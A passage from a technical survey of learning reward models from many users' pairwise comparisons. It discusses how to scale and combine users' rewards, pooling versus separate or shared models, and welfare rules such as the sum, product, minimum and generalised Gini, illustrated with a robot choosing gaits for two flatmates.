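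Users may differ in how noisy their answers are, because one may be more practised, less tired or more patient than another. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, adds that a comparison can be hard either because the options are close in value or because a large difference between them is difficult to notice. Both produce answers near 50–50, and a Bradley-Terry model fits both as a small gap in value. If the sleeper judges footsteps from videos with poor sound, the fitted model will imply that the sleeper hardly minds noise. More answers of the same kind will not correct this. Even to learn which option the sleeper prefers at a fixed error rate, the minimum number of answers grows as $1/\beta^2$ when attention $\beta$ is low, so a tenth of the attention requires about a hundred times as many answers.

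### Multiplying rewards

Some welfare rules multiply users' values instead of adding them, which favours policies that leave nobody with very little. Multiplying avoids the scale problem, because tripling A's values triples the product for every policy and leaves their ranking unchanged. But the ranking still depends on where zero is set. If one policy gives two users values of 4 and 1, and another gives them 2 and 2, both products are 4. Adding 1 to every value changes the products to 10 and 9, which favours the first policy. Subtracting 0.5 instead changes them to 1.75 and 2.25, which favours the second.

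A shift this large can come from a small change in the reward model. With a discount factor of 0.99, an extra 0.01 at every step adds 1 to the return of a run that never ends. In tasks that can end early, such as landing a spacecraft, the constant matters even with one user, because a positive constant rewards the agent for staying in the air.

The table below changes only the second user's values, and compares the two policies under the sum, the product and the minimum.

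| | Original values | Second user's values tripled | Second user's values raised by 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values | (4, 1) and (2, 2) | (4, 3) and (2, 6) | (4, 3) and (2, 4) |
| Sum | 5 and 4 | 7 and 8 | 7 and 6 |
| Product | 4 and 4 | 12 and 12 | 12 and 8 |
| Minimum | 1 and 2 | 3 and 2 | 3 and 2 |

Tripling reverses the sum, raising breaks the tie between the products, and either change reverses the minimum.

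Zhong, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Pluralistic Alignment*, set the zero point by assumption. They add the same constant to every user's reward, large enough to keep all the values positive, because a product of two negative values would count as a gain. They acknowledge that the constant cancels from every comparison, that a different one may lead to a different policy, and that their guarantees hold only for the constant chosen. Choosing a very large constant also affects the result, because the product rule behaves more like a sum as the constant grows. With 100 added to each value in the original example, the products are 10,504 and 10,404, so the policy with the larger sum wins.

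### Putting users on a common scale

The usual remedy is to standardise each user's rewards by subtracting their average over a shared pool of behaviour and dividing by their standard deviation. *To Go Far, Go Together* (Kim and Choi, 2026) does this so that one setting for how far a policy may drift from its starting point suits every user's reward model. Standardising is reasonable for that purpose, but using it to compare users assumes that they all have the same amount at stake across the pool. In the example of A and B, standardising over the two policies produces a tie, which is right if A is merely more consistent than B but wrong if A cares more.

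The result also depends on what is in the pool. With Dash, Trot and Creep in the pool, the standardised sum selects Trot. Suppose we add a gait called Stampede, which scores 10 for speed and −10 for quiet. Its reward is 6 for the hurried flatmate and −6 for the sleeper, so both prefer Dash to it. But adding it roughly triples the spread of the sleeper's rewards, from 1.7 to 5.4, while the hurried flatmate's spread falls slightly to 1.5. The differences between the sleeper's rewards for the original three gaits now count for about a third as much, and the sum selects Dash, which is noisier than Trot.

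Percentiles are less sensitive to a single extreme clip. A user's score for a behaviour is then the share of the pool that the user likes no better than that behaviour. Kim and Choi use percentiles to find the user whom their current policies serve worst, and to decide whose reward model to train on next. Because a percentile depends only on order, neither the zero nor the noise level affects it, but it also loses the sizes of the gaps. The two flatmates rank the three gaits in opposite orders, so with those gaits as the pool, every gait gets the same total and Trot loses its advantage as a compromise. The pool matters here too, since adding ten near-copies of Creep would push the scores of Dash and Trot further apart for anyone who ranks Creep between them.

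A third approach, used in *The Missing Coefficients* (2026), describes a person's preferences as weights on several given reward functions and requires the weights to add up to 1. This separates the weights from the noise level, because the weights can no longer all be tripled. When comparing users, however, it assumes that everyone cares the same total amount. It also requires the reward functions to be the same for everyone. LEMUR's user profiles also add up to 1, but each user's network estimates its own components, and their size can still vary.

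Designers could instead ask people how strongly they feel. Whitfill and Slocum (2025) argue for this in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*. In their example, correcting a spelling mistake and correcting dangerous medical advice might both win nearly 100% of comparisons, and a Bradley-Terry model would then treat them as equally important. They prove that no method that uses only which response is better can always find the most preferred model. Their theorem covers one person's trade-offs between prompts (they take the preference to be the developer's), not trade-offs between people.

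Five labellers stated how much they would pay for the better of two responses, making over 25,000 such judgements. They reported that each judgement took roughly 6–10% longer than an ordinary comparison. A model trained on these amounts predicted new amounts with 56% less squared error than one trained on plain choices. This is good evidence that the amounts were not just noise, but weaker evidence that they measure utility, because the models were tested on amounts of the same kind.

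Money is a common unit between people only if a pound is worth the same to each of them. A rich flatmate could outbid a poor one just to avoid a slight inconvenience. Whitfill and Slocum assume that utility is linear in money, and suggest dividing each labeller's amounts by the standard deviation of those amounts. This is standardisation again, and it removes any real differences in how much people care along with the differences in wealth.

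Skalse and colleagues' results imply that a person's preferences between lotteries over whole runs determine the relative sizes of the reward gaps between runs. This requires neither money nor an assumption about noise. If the hurried flatmate is indifferent between a certain Trot and a 62% chance of Dash with Creep otherwise, Trot's reward for that flatmate lies 62% of the way from Creep's to Dash's. The sleeper can answer similar questions, but we can't tell from the two sets of answers how large one flatmate's whole range of rewards is compared with the other's.

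### The debate about comparing people's utilities

Economists faced this problem long before reward models existed. In a 1938 comment, Lionel Robbins told of a Brahmin who rejected utilitarian sums because, he said, he was ten times as capable of happiness as an untouchable. Robbins had no sympathy with this view, but knew of no observation that would prove it wrong. The factor of ten is a claim about scale, like the factor of three between A and B.

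Many later writers took Robbins to have declared such comparisons meaningless. According to Mises Wire, this is a misreading, although the outlet belongs to the Austrian school of economics, which does reject them. Robbins was willing to treat people as equal when judging policies, and objected only to presenting that as a scientific finding. In *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1997, first published in 1938), he calls the practical implications of his disagreement with a fellow economist "very slender". Similarly, it could make little practical difference whether a designer who standardises rewards treats equal stakes as a scientific finding or admits that they are an ethical assumption.

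John Harsanyi gave the best-known defence of the weighted sum in *Cardinal welfare, individualistic ethics, and interpersonal comparisons of utility* (1955). He derived it from the axioms for rational choice under risk and a condition linking social preferences to individual ones. A policy maximises the same form of sum under its policy weights. The derivation does not supply the weights. Harsanyi held that whether they have an objective basis or rest on a value judgement depends on how much is known about the individuals.

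One proposal comes close to giving the raw Bradley-Terry scores a meaning. In *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, Ng defends comparisons between people using the economist Francis Edgeworth's idea of the smallest increase in happiness that a person can perceive. If every such increase counts equally, the unit depends on how finely each person can tell things apart. Adding fitted rewards without rescaling does something similar, since it treats any gap that produces 73% agreement as one unit for every user. But a user can notice a difference between two video clips without noticing any difference in their own happiness. A trained listener who can distinguish every footstep would therefore count for more than someone the footsteps keep awake.

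Around 1970, Amartya Sen distinguished comparing levels (is the sleeper worse off than the flatmate?) from comparing differences (does the sleeper lose more than the flatmate gains?). Maximizing the sum of rewards requires comparing only differences, while maximizing the minimum requires comparing levels. Sen also argued that comparability can be partial, so a rough exchange rate between two people may be enough. Among the gaits, for example, trot has the highest sum as long as one flatmate's unit is worth between 0.62 and 1.63 of the other's, so a designer who is confident of that range does not need the exact figure. This approach avoids most of the difficulties above. A designer can easily check whether a rough rate is enough by recomputing the best policy under several plausible scales and seeing whether it changes.

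### Users whose answers form cycles

Everything so far assumes that each user has some reward to recover. Xing gives an exact test of whether one exists. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the log-odds of choosing one option over another equal the difference between their scores. Around any closed loop of options these differences must cancel:

$$(r_A - r_B) + (r_B - r_C) + (r_C - r_A) = 0.$$

If the observed log-odds of a user's choices sum to zero around every loop of comparisons, a reward fits them exactly, and it is unique up to an added constant. No reward can exactly fit a user who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. An exact fit can also be impossible without such a cycle. For example, if a user prefers A to B 73% of the time and B to C 73% of the time, an exact fit requires them to prefer A to C 88% of the time, so no reward fits exactly if the real figure is 60%.

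A fitted reward model can rank a user's options wrongly when some differences are easier to notice than others, even if the user usually picks the better option in every pair. Suppose a user truly ranks A above B above C, and picks A over B 60% of the time, A over C 60% and B over C 88%, because only the difference between B and C is easy to see. If the user judges all three pairs equally often, B wins 64% of its comparisons and A wins 60%, so the fitted model ranks B first. Fitting a separate model for each user does not prevent this error, since it arises within one person's answers.

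Pooling users' comparisons can also create cycles that no single user has. For example, three users could have the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB. Each user is consistent, so a separate reward model can fit each one, but two thirds of them prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. Xing examined 15,001 votes on 32 language models from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare two models' answers. The cyclic part made up 4.2% of the variation in log-odds, while sampling noise alone would produce about 2.5%. The excess is statistically clear but small, and Xing notes that combining different voters and prompts could have produced it, so it is weak evidence of how often one person's preferences are cyclic.

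For users with cyclic preferences, Zhong and colleagues drop the reward and estimate each user's probability of preferring every option to every other. They then look for a randomised choice that no alternative beats more than half the time on average across users. In a symmetrical cycle of three options, this means choosing each option a third of the time.

### Options a user cannot rank

A user may also find two options incomparable because each is better in some respect. Christiano and colleagues left such pairs out of the data, but Drago and colleagues learn from them. Their model allows four answers and gives the user a separate utility for each of several objectives.

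With two objectives, let $x$ and $y$ be the first clip's advantage on each. The model gives every possible answer a score, and the probability of an answer is proportional to the exponential of its score:

| Answer | Score |
|---|---|
| First is better | $(x+y)/2$ |
| Second is better | $-(x+y)/2$ |
| Equally good | $a$ |
| Incomparable | $b + g\,\lvert x-y\rvert/\sqrt{2}$ |

Here $a$ and $b$ are the person's general tendencies to give the last two answers, and $g$ is their sensitivity to conflict. With $a = 0.5$, $b = 0$ and $g = 0.5$, if the first clip is better by 2 on both objectives, the person prefers it with probability 73% and calls the pair incomparable with probability 10%. If it is better by 3 on speed and worse by 3 on quiet, the probability of "incomparable" rises to 70%. If no objectives conflict and the person never gives the last two answers, the model reduces to ordinary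 Bradley-Terry.

Fitting such a model is harder than fitting ordinary comparisons. Drago and colleagues prove that with two or more objectives, no model that behaves sensibly at the extremes has a convex loss. "Incomparable" has to be the most likely answer when the first clip is far faster and far noisier, and also when it is far slower and far quieter. Halfway between those cases the clips are identical, so "equally good" has to be the most likely answer. The loss for an answer of "incomparable" is therefore low at both extremes and higher in the middle, so it is not convex. As a result, training can settle in a local minimum instead of the global one. The bound on the resulting error includes a term that grows with how often the person says "incomparable" and does not shrink with more data. For two objectives, there is a procedure that finds the global minimum in reasonable time, but for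 three this is still an open problem.

Even a model that fits the answers perfectly may not recover the true utilities. Assuming that utilities are weighted sums of known features and that the questions are varied enough, the answers determine the total utility across objectives. They determine the conflict between objectives only up to scale, because doubling the conflict and halving $g$ gives the same predictions. If a clip's true advantages are 3 on speed and −1 on quiet, the learner might recover 2 and 0, which have the same total and half the conflict. The answers also don't identify which objective is which, so 0 and 2 would fit equally well. With three or more objectives, infinitely many rotations of the conflict fit the data.

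The consequences for choosing a policy are milder than this suggests. The policy that maximizes total reward can always be recovered. With two objectives, policies trained on weighted sums of the learned rewards are also optimal for some weighting of the true rewards, although they may cover only part of the Pareto front. With three objectives, policies trained with weights far from equal are only approximately Pareto-optimal, and with more than three, the guarantees are so weak that they provide almost no information.

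When each flatmate answers alone, the learner knows whose reward is whose but has no common scale on which to add them. The problem is nearly the opposite when one person answers for both flatmates and says "incomparable" whenever the two would disagree. The learner could then recover the flatmates' total utility, provided that person weighs them equally, but not which flatmate wanted speed. If a flatmate answering alone is torn between two clips but has to choose anyway, and their answers split evenly, the learner can't tell this from indifference.

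## Theory: assumptions about how users' preferences relate, and their cost in data

LEMUR learns each user's model only from that user's answers. This is the safest choice if users' preferences are unrelated, but it wastes data if they are related. Other methods need fewer comparisons because they assume some relation between users' preferences. If that assumption is wrong, they make errors that further comparisons won't correct.

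To put the methods side by side, suppose that $d$ known features $\phi(\sigma)$ describe each clip and that user $j$'s utility is a weighted sum of them, $U_j(\sigma) = \theta_j^\top \phi(\sigma)$. (In this section $d$ counts features, not LEMUR's hidden reward components.) For a language model, the features are typically the numbers in its last internal layer. Liu and colleagues list sizes from 768 for the smallest GPT-2 to 12,288 for GPT-3. The methods differ in how they tie the users' weights $\theta_1,\dots,\theta_m$ together:

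| Assumption | Formula | Weights to estimate for 1,000 users and 1,000 features |
|---|---|---|
| All users are alike (pooled) | $\theta_j = \theta$ | 1,000 |
| There are $K$ types of user | $\theta_j = \theta_{(c)}$, where $c$ is user $j$'s type | 5,000 if $K=5$, plus each user's type |
| Users share a basis of $q$ dimensions | $\theta_j = B\alpha_j$, where $B$ is $d \times q$ | 6,000 if $q=3$ |
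| Users come from one population | $\theta_j \sim \mathcal H$ | 1,000,000, but other users' answers inform each estimate |
| No relation (separate) | each $\theta_j$ is free | 1,000,000 |

The first three assumptions get steadily weaker, because pooling is the case of a single type and $K$ types always fit inside a basis of $K$ dimensions. A population distribution $\mathcal H$ makes some weights more likely than others but need not rule any out.

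### Pooling everyone's comparisons

In the gait example a pooled reward model still ranked Trot first, because Trot had the highest average utility. Zhong and colleagues give an example without that help. Two groups of equal size value three options as follows:

| Option | First group | Second group | Sum | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | ½ | ½ | 1 | ¼ | ½ |
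| C | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Under the Bradley-Terry model, the first group picks A over B 62% of the time and the second group does so 38% of the time, so A and B each win half of the pooled comparisons. The other two pairs also split evenly. The pooled model therefore gives all three options the same score, and the agent may pick A or C by chance, either of which leaves one group with nothing. If the system keeps the groups' answers apart, it can learn both sets of rewards and determine that B has the highest product and the highest minimum. The zero-point problem doesn't affect the choice of B here, since B still has the highest product after adding any positive constant to every value.

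A designer who only wants the highest sum loses nothing by pooling in this example, because the three options tie. For any other aim, the pooled shares lack the necessary information, since they would be the same if nobody cared which option the agent chose. If B is worth 0.4 to each group instead of 0.5, A and C each beat B 52% of the time, and the pooled model ranks B last even though B is still the only option that gives both groups something.

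Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out what pooling computes in general. They prove that the pooled model ranks options by their Borda count, a quantity from voting theory. An option's Borda count is the average probability that it wins against the other options:

$$\mathrm{BC}(a) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal A|}\sum_{b \in \mathcal A} P(a \succ b),$$

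where $\mathcal A$ is the set of options and $P$ averages over users. The proof assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a model flexible enough to give every option any score. For users who answer without noise, they show that the Borda count equals the average of the users' percentile scores. Pooling therefore has the same weaknesses as putting users on a common scale by percentiles.

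Their example is a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Information about the Pell Grant, which supports low-income students in the United States, slightly annoys the richer majority and matters a great deal to the rest. Suppose that for three students an answer without this information is better by 1, and for a fourth it is worse by 4. (This takes for granted a common scale for the four students.) The first three each prefer the shorter answer 73% of the time and the fourth does so 2% of the time, so it wins 55% of the pooled comparisons. But its mean advantage is

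$$\frac{1+1+1-4}{4} = -0.25.$$

A pooled model would teach the chatbot to leave the grant out. The fourth student has four times as much at stake as each of the others, but this raises that student's chance of choosing the answer that is better for them only from 73% to 98%. Siththaranjan and colleagues add that underweighting strong preferences isn't always bad, since a system that catered to whoever felt most strongly could be dangerous.

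Pooling ranks options by mean utility if each user's departures from the average are independent across options and have the same distribution for every option. Some unusual distributions are exceptions. These conditions describe random error reasonably well but fit the flatmates poorly, because the hurried flatmate values Dash at 2.4 above the average and Creep at 1.8 below it, and the sleeper does the reverse.

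A better algorithm would not solve the problem either. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no deterministic method can always recover the ranking by mean utility from anonymous comparisons, however many it has. Their method still pools the data, but it estimates the spread of each option's utilities as well as the mean, so a designer can see where users might disagree. This helps when the disagreement affects the pooled shares. In the A, B, C example it doesn't, because options with equal means have a predicted share of 50% whatever their spreads are.

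*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures how much average utility pooling can lose. Its measure, "distortion", is the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the learned policy's average utility. When $\beta$, the consistency parameter of the Bradley-Terry model, is large, pooled reward learning has a distortion of at least about $\beta$. If the policy also has to stay close to a starting policy, the distortion can grow exponentially with $\beta$ or have no limit, depending on which pairs users compare. The best available guarantee is about $\beta/2$, achieved by a method that looks for a policy no other policy beats more than half the time. At $\beta = 10$, pooling could deliver roughly a tenth of the best average utility, and the method with the best guarantee could still deliver only a fifth. Typical losses may be far smaller than these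 worst cases.

### Asking the same user more than once

A system can do better if it knows which answers came from the same user, even if it never builds a model of that user. Aiyer and Shao study this in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* They want to rank language models by average utility. Each user compares the same two models $t$ times on some task, and all users have the same known $\beta$.

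With one comparison per user ($t=1$), the ranking can be impossible to recover from any number of users. For example, the four students choose the shorter answer 55% of the time, and so does a crowd in which everyone prefers it by 0.21. Yet the students' mean utility is higher for the longer answer, unlike the crowd's. If everyone is asked twice, the students pick the shorter answer both times in 40% of cases and the crowd in 31%. Two comparisons per user are enough to tell these populations apart, but other populations match on two and differ only on the third.

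If the average utilities of any two models differ by at least $\Delta$, the number of repeats needed is of order $\log(1/\Delta)$, and Aiyer and Shao prove that no method can improve on this rate. The obvious method, which estimates each user's utility gap, clips the estimate to the range of possible gaps, and averages over users, needs of order $1/\Delta^2$ repeats. This is because when a user's true gap is at the top of the range, any error makes the clipped estimate too low, so the errors don't cancel in the average. For $\Delta = 0.01$, ignoring constants, the obvious method needs 10,000 repeats instead of about 5.

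One of their remedies is simple. If a user picks the first option $W$ times out of $t$, the estimated gap is

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\big(H_W - H_{t-W}\big), \qquad H_W = 1 + \tfrac12 + \dots + \tfrac1W, \quad H_0 = 0.$$

With $\beta = 1$, a user who picks the first option all five times gets an estimate of 2.28, whereas the usual log-odds would be infinite. Each user's estimate is rough, but the average over many users is nearly right. For utilities between 0 and 1, the remaining bias is at most 0.19 with five repeats, 0.02 with ten and 0.0005 with twenty. Another of their methods picks the number of repeats at random for each user and needs only a constant number on average.

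This means a few answers from each of many users are enough to rank options by average utility, but they have to be a kind of data that hardly anyone collects. In the Chatbot Arena data that Aiyer and Shao cite, 90,000 users cast 240,000 votes, an average of fewer than three each. A user's repeated answers also have to be independent. Someone who sees the same pair five times in a row will probably remember the first answer and give it again, and the formula would treat that as a strong preference. Because the ranking uses average utility, a council or a pair of flatmates couldn't use it to see who would lose from the top option.

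### Sorting users into types

Clustering keeps some of the disagreement. Park and colleagues fit $K$ reward models at once and match each user to whichever model predicts that user's answers best:

$$\max_{\theta_{(1)},\dots,\theta_{(K)}} \; \sum_{j=1}^{m} \; \max_{c \in \{1,\dots,K\}} \; \sum_{i \in D_j} \log P_{\theta_{(c)}}(y_i).$$

Here $D_j$ contains user $j$'s comparisons and $y_i$ is the answer to comparison $i$. A natural way to solve this is to alternate between assigning every user to a type and refitting each type's model to its members' answers. Nobody has to label the types in advance, but the data must record which answers came from the same person. Park and colleagues clustered users because training a language model for every individual may be infeasible, while training a handful is feasible.

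A user who falls between two types always gets the wrong model. Suppose the types match the two flatmates, and a third person weighs speed and quiet equally. That person is indifferent between the clip that scores (3, 1) and the clip that scores (1, 3), but one type's model predicts a 77% chance of choosing the first clip and the other's predicts 23%. If the types have many other members, neither prediction moves much towards 50%, however many questions this person answers.

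More types reduce this error but leave less data for each. Park and colleagues prove a bound on the users' total loss that includes both effects. One term grows with $K$, and another measures how far users' answers differ from those of their type, which should shrink as $K$ grows. The bound improves slowly with data. Because it involves a fourth root, halving the part due to limited data takes about sixteen times as many comparisons per user, compared with four times as many at a square-root rate.

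Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, combine types with a common reward vector. Its entries stand for values such as safety or comfort, everyone in a type shares the same weights on them, and the reward for user $j$ is

$$r_j(s,a) = \mathbf w_{(c)}^\top \mathbf r(s,a).$$

The system asks each user which clip they prefer overall and which clip better serves each value. It learns the reward vector from the answers about each value and the weights from the overall preferences. It also chooses the number of types, up to a maximum, by balancing how well the types predict their members' answers against how distinct the types are.

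Their method assumes that users nearly agree on what each value means and differ only in how much it matters to them. This is plausible in a field such as medicine, their example, but could easily fail in the flat, where one person might take "quiet" to mean a low average volume and the other no sudden clatter. The common reward vector would then contain a compromise definition of quiet that fits neither person, and no choice of weights could correct it.

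The only tests so far used simulated users. In a firefighting task, 15 users held five different sets of weights. The method found four or five types and correctly predicted 97% of held-out comparisons. In a driving task with 28 users and 14 sets of weights, it found only four to six types but still predicted 91%. Users with different weights evidently agree on most pairs, so a few types are enough to predict most of their choices. The remaining 9% could still matter a lot if it contains the pairs on which users of the same type conflict.

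### Sharing a basis

A shared basis lets users differ, but only in a limited number of ways. Zhong and colleagues write each user's weights as $\theta_j = B\alpha_j$. The shared matrix $B$ turns $d$ features into $q$ broader qualities, and the $q$ numbers in $\alpha_j$ describe how user $j$ values them. The system estimates $B$ and all the $\alpha_j$ together, so the sleeper's answers help it learn what footsteps sound like, while each flatmate has a separate weight for how much they mind them.

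The natural benchmark is the accuracy of a model fitted to one user alone. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, give it as follows. With $n$ comparisons, and with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\lVert \hat\theta - \theta \rVert_{\Sigma} \;\lesssim\; \sqrt{\frac{d + \log(1/\delta)}{n}}.$$

The left side is the typical (root-mean-square) error in the predicted utility gap, over the pairs the user compared. The sign $\lesssim$ means "at most, up to a constant". Under the shared basis, Zhong and colleagues prove that with the same probability every user's error satisfies

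$$\lVert \hat\theta_j - \theta_j \rVert_{\Sigma_j} \;\lesssim\; \sqrt{\frac1n\left(q^2 + \frac{d\,q^2\log d}{m} + \log\frac m\delta\right)}.$$

The middle term in the brackets represents the data needed to learn the basis, with each of the $m$ users supplying a share. The table below compares the bracketed quantity with its counterpart for separate fitting, $d + \log(m/\delta)$, when there are 1,000 features, three shared dimensions and $\delta = 0.05$.

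| Users | Shared basis | Separate models |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6,231 | 1,005 |
| 63 | 1,003 | 1,007 |
| 1,000 | 81 | 1,010 |

For the same guarantee, the shared basis needs fewer comparisons than separate models when there are more than about 63 users. It needs about a twelfth as many with 1,000 users, but about six times as many with 10.

These are upper bounds with unknown constants, so they don't show which method is more accurate in a given case. For a simulation by Zhong and colleagues with 24 users, 24 features and three shared dimensions, the formulas give 44 for the shared basis and 30 for separate models. The bounds therefore favour separate models, but the shared basis led to better policies at every sample size tested, from 150 to 3,000 comparisons per user. However, the simulation assumed that users share a three-dimensional basis, which may not be true of real users.

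The theorem also has a less visible but more restrictive condition, that $n$ must be much larger than $d + \log(m/\delta)$. With 1,000 features, each user must already have answered well over 1,000 questions, and by then a separate model is fairly accurate too. The theorem therefore guarantees better accuracy for users who have given plenty of feedback, but it doesn't cover users with only 200 answers, whom sharing would help most. Sharing may well work for them, but experiments would have to test that.

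The theorem also requires diverse users, whose coefficients $\alpha_j$ vary in all $q$ dimensions by comparable amounts. Some users can agree, but a thousand people with identical tastes would reveal only one direction of the basis. This condition can fail when users' objectives conflict. If 999 people care only about speed and one cares only about clatter, the data from the 999 contain almost nothing about how to recognise clatter. The system has to learn it from one person's answers, as it would with a separate model. If the designer sets $q$ too low, the best-fitting basis may leave clatter out altogether, and that person would be worse off than with a separate model.

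The coverage condition requires that the pairs users compare, taken together, differ in every direction of the feature space. If the two clips in each pair are always equally loud, users' answers contain no information about their preferences for loudness. For the resulting policy to be good, the comparisons must also cover the kind of behaviour that the best policy would produce.

Sharing is most attractive when a new user arrives. Park and colleagues keep the learned basis fixed and estimate only the new user's $q$ coefficients, which in this example means three numbers instead of 1,000. But this works only if the new user's tastes fit the existing basis. If a guest is the first user to care about the robot's smell, there is no coefficient for it. Collecting more answers from the guest would only bring the estimate closer to the best approximation based on qualities that earlier users cared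 about.

### Drawing users from a common population

The population assumption treats each user's weights as a draw from a distribution $\mathcal H$, without confining users to a fixed set of dimensions. Data from earlier users therefore provide a starting guess for the next user's weights, and this guess has less influence as the new user answers more questions.

Suppose that across the population the utility gap between two clips has a mean of 1.2 and a standard deviation of 0.3, both roughly known. A new user judges the pair ten times and picks the first clip four times, which alone implies a gap of −0.4. The standard formula for normal distributions averages this estimate with the population mean, weighting each by its precision, and gives 0.9. After 200 answers in the same proportion, it gives −0.1. Starting from the population mean removes a lot of noise for a typical user, but it delays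 the correct answer for an unusual one, because the early estimates contradict that user's own answers. This error shrinks with more data, unlike the error from a badly chosen type or basis.

Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, train one transformer, the kind of network behind language models, on many users' comparisons. The network takes a few of a new user's answers as input and predicts the next one, without retraining. They prove that for some users the prediction stays wrong even with unlimited answers. The network they analyse summarises the answers by an average, which grows more slowly than the strength of the user's preference. Suppose the utility gap between the options is 1 on every question for one user and 3 for another. Their averages are 0.46 and 0.91, so the second is about twice the first instead of three times. The network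 can only rescale the average by a fixed factor. If that factor is right for the first user, the network predicts that the second will choose their favourite 88% of the time, but the true figure is 95%.

They conclude that comparisons alone are not enough for this kind of adaptation, and they add each user's response time as a measure of preference strength. This conclusion is too broad because their proof covers only a network with a single simplified layer. As the data grow, ordinary logistic regression on one user's answers recovers the same weights, as the single-user benchmark shows. The bias therefore comes from the network's shortcut, not from missing information in the comparisons. The result is still a useful warning, because a system that adapts quickly to new users may have errors that a slower, separate fit for each user would not.

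### What separate models still assume

Separate reward models make none of these assumptions about how users relate, so each model's accuracy follows the single-user formula whatever the other users are like. LEMUR's main experiments test this independence only weakly, because the scripted users' utilities are all weighted sums of the same reward components. These users therefore share a basis, in the terms of this section, and Adikari and colleagues fit them with models that ignore it. The experiments don't show how the method performs when users attend to entirely different things. A method that used the shared basis might also have needed fewer comparisons, at least with many users. With only two users it would gain little, since any two sets of weights fit in a two-dimensional basis.

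Fitting users separately also requires the system to know who gave each answer. If a fifth of the answers recorded as the sleeper's actually came from the other flatmate, the fitted gap on the earlier pair of clips would be −0.67 instead of −1.2, and collecting more answers with the same share of errors would not correct it. Zhong and colleagues explicitly assume that the system observes users' identities and that these persist. They also allow a "user" to be a group with several people answering for it. The members' answers are then pooled, and a compromise between them could go unnoticed.

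Each user's preferences must also stay the same while the system learns them. Sun, Xu and Wei point out that people's judgements shift as they gain experience and as their goals change. A user who moves from night shifts to day shifts may give half their answers with one set of preferences and half with another. A single model of that person then has the same problem as a pooled model of two people. The model can learn both sets of preferences if the robot's state includes the shift pattern, but the designer has to anticipate this.

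Every user must also answer enough questions. The average visitor in the early Chatbot Arena data cast only two or three votes. A separate model fitted to so few votes is close to useless, while a method with a shared basis or a population distribution can still make a reasonable guess about that user. Users must also answer sincerely, but someone who knows how the system will combine the rewards may have a reason not to.

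Finally, adding the users' rewards makes sense only if each reward describes what that user wants for themselves. Suppose the hurried flatmate is considerate and values the sleeper's utility as much as their own. Their comparisons will reflect this, and a separate model can easily fit them. But when the agent adds the two learned rewards, it counts the sleeper's utility twice, once through each flatmate. The totals become 15.6 for Dash, 19.2 for Trot and 19.8 for Creep, so with equal policy weights the agent chooses Creep instead of the Trot it would have chosen for two self-interested flatmates. Some people would say the considerate flatmate asked for this slower robot, and others that the agent should count each person's comfort only once. Comparisons can't settle this, because they don't show whose comfort a user had in mind.

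## Theory: choosing policies once the rewards are learned

Suppose the robot has learned both flatmates' rewards perfectly, on a common scale. It can predict how much each of them values every gait, but it still needs a rule for choosing one when both are at home. Fitting a pooled reward model to the data sets such a rule as a side effect, but fitting separate models does not. Zhong and colleagues therefore separate the statistical problem of estimating what each user wants, where more comparisons help, from the normative problem of choosing a rule to combine the estimates, where they do not.

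### Four welfare rules

Let $v_j$ be the expected return of a policy to user $j$. Three common welfare rules score the policy by the mean of these values, by their product (or Nash welfare, after the mathematician John Nash), or by their minimum. A fourth, the generalised Gini rule, sorts the users from worst off to best off and gives the worse off more weight:

$$\sum_{k=1}^{m} g_k\, v_{(k)}, \qquad v_{(1)} \le \dots \le v_{(m)}, \qquad g_1 \ge \dots \ge g_m \ge 0, \qquad \sum_{k=1}^{m} g_k = 1.$$

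The table applies all four rules to four invented gaits. The Gini weights are 0.7 for the worse-off flatmate and 0.3 for the other.

| Gait | Hurried flatmate | Sleeper | Mean | Product | Minimum | Gini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sprint | 24 | 4 | 14 | 96 | 4 | 10 |
| Jog | 18 | 8 | 13 | 144 | 8 | 11 |
| Walk | 14 | 10 | 12 | 140 | 10 | 11.2 |
| Tiptoe | 11 | 11 | 11 | 121 | 11 | 11 |

The mean picks Sprint, the product Jog, the Gini rule Walk and the minimum Tiptoe. The product responds to proportional changes. Moving from Sprint to Jog doubles the sleeper's value and reduces the hurried flatmate's by a quarter, so the product rises. Moving on to Walk raises the sleeper's value by 25% and lowers the other's by 22%, so the product falls slightly. The minimum rule allows any loss to the better-off flatmate, even in the last step from Walk to Tiptoe, where that flatmate loses 3 and the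 other gains 1.

A designer can treat the Gini weights as a dial. As the weight on the worse-off flatmate rises from 0.5 to 1, the choice moves from Sprint to Jog at 0.6, to Walk at about 0.67 and to Tiptoe at 0.75. Zhong and colleagues describe another dial, the isoelastic family of rules:

$$W_\alpha = \Big(\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^{m} v_j^{\alpha}\Big)^{1/\alpha}.$$

Setting $\alpha = 1$ gives the mean. As $\alpha$ approaches 0, the formula approaches the geometric mean, which ranks policies the same way the product does, and as $\alpha$ goes to minus infinity, it approaches the minimum. At $\alpha = -1$, Walk scores highest. The designer cannot determine either parameter from feedback about gaits, however much is collected. The results also depend on the scale or zero point of each user's values, which comparisons alone do not determine.

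Unlike policy weights, which are assigned to particular people, Gini weights are assigned by rank, from worst off to best off. In the table the sleeper is never the better off, so fixed policy weights of 0.3 for the hurried flatmate and 0.7 for the sleeper would give the same scores. But suppose the robot could also stand still, which is worth 2 to the hurried flatmate and 24 to the sleeper. With fixed weights, standing still would score 17.4 and the robot would choose it, while under the Gini rule it would score 8.6.

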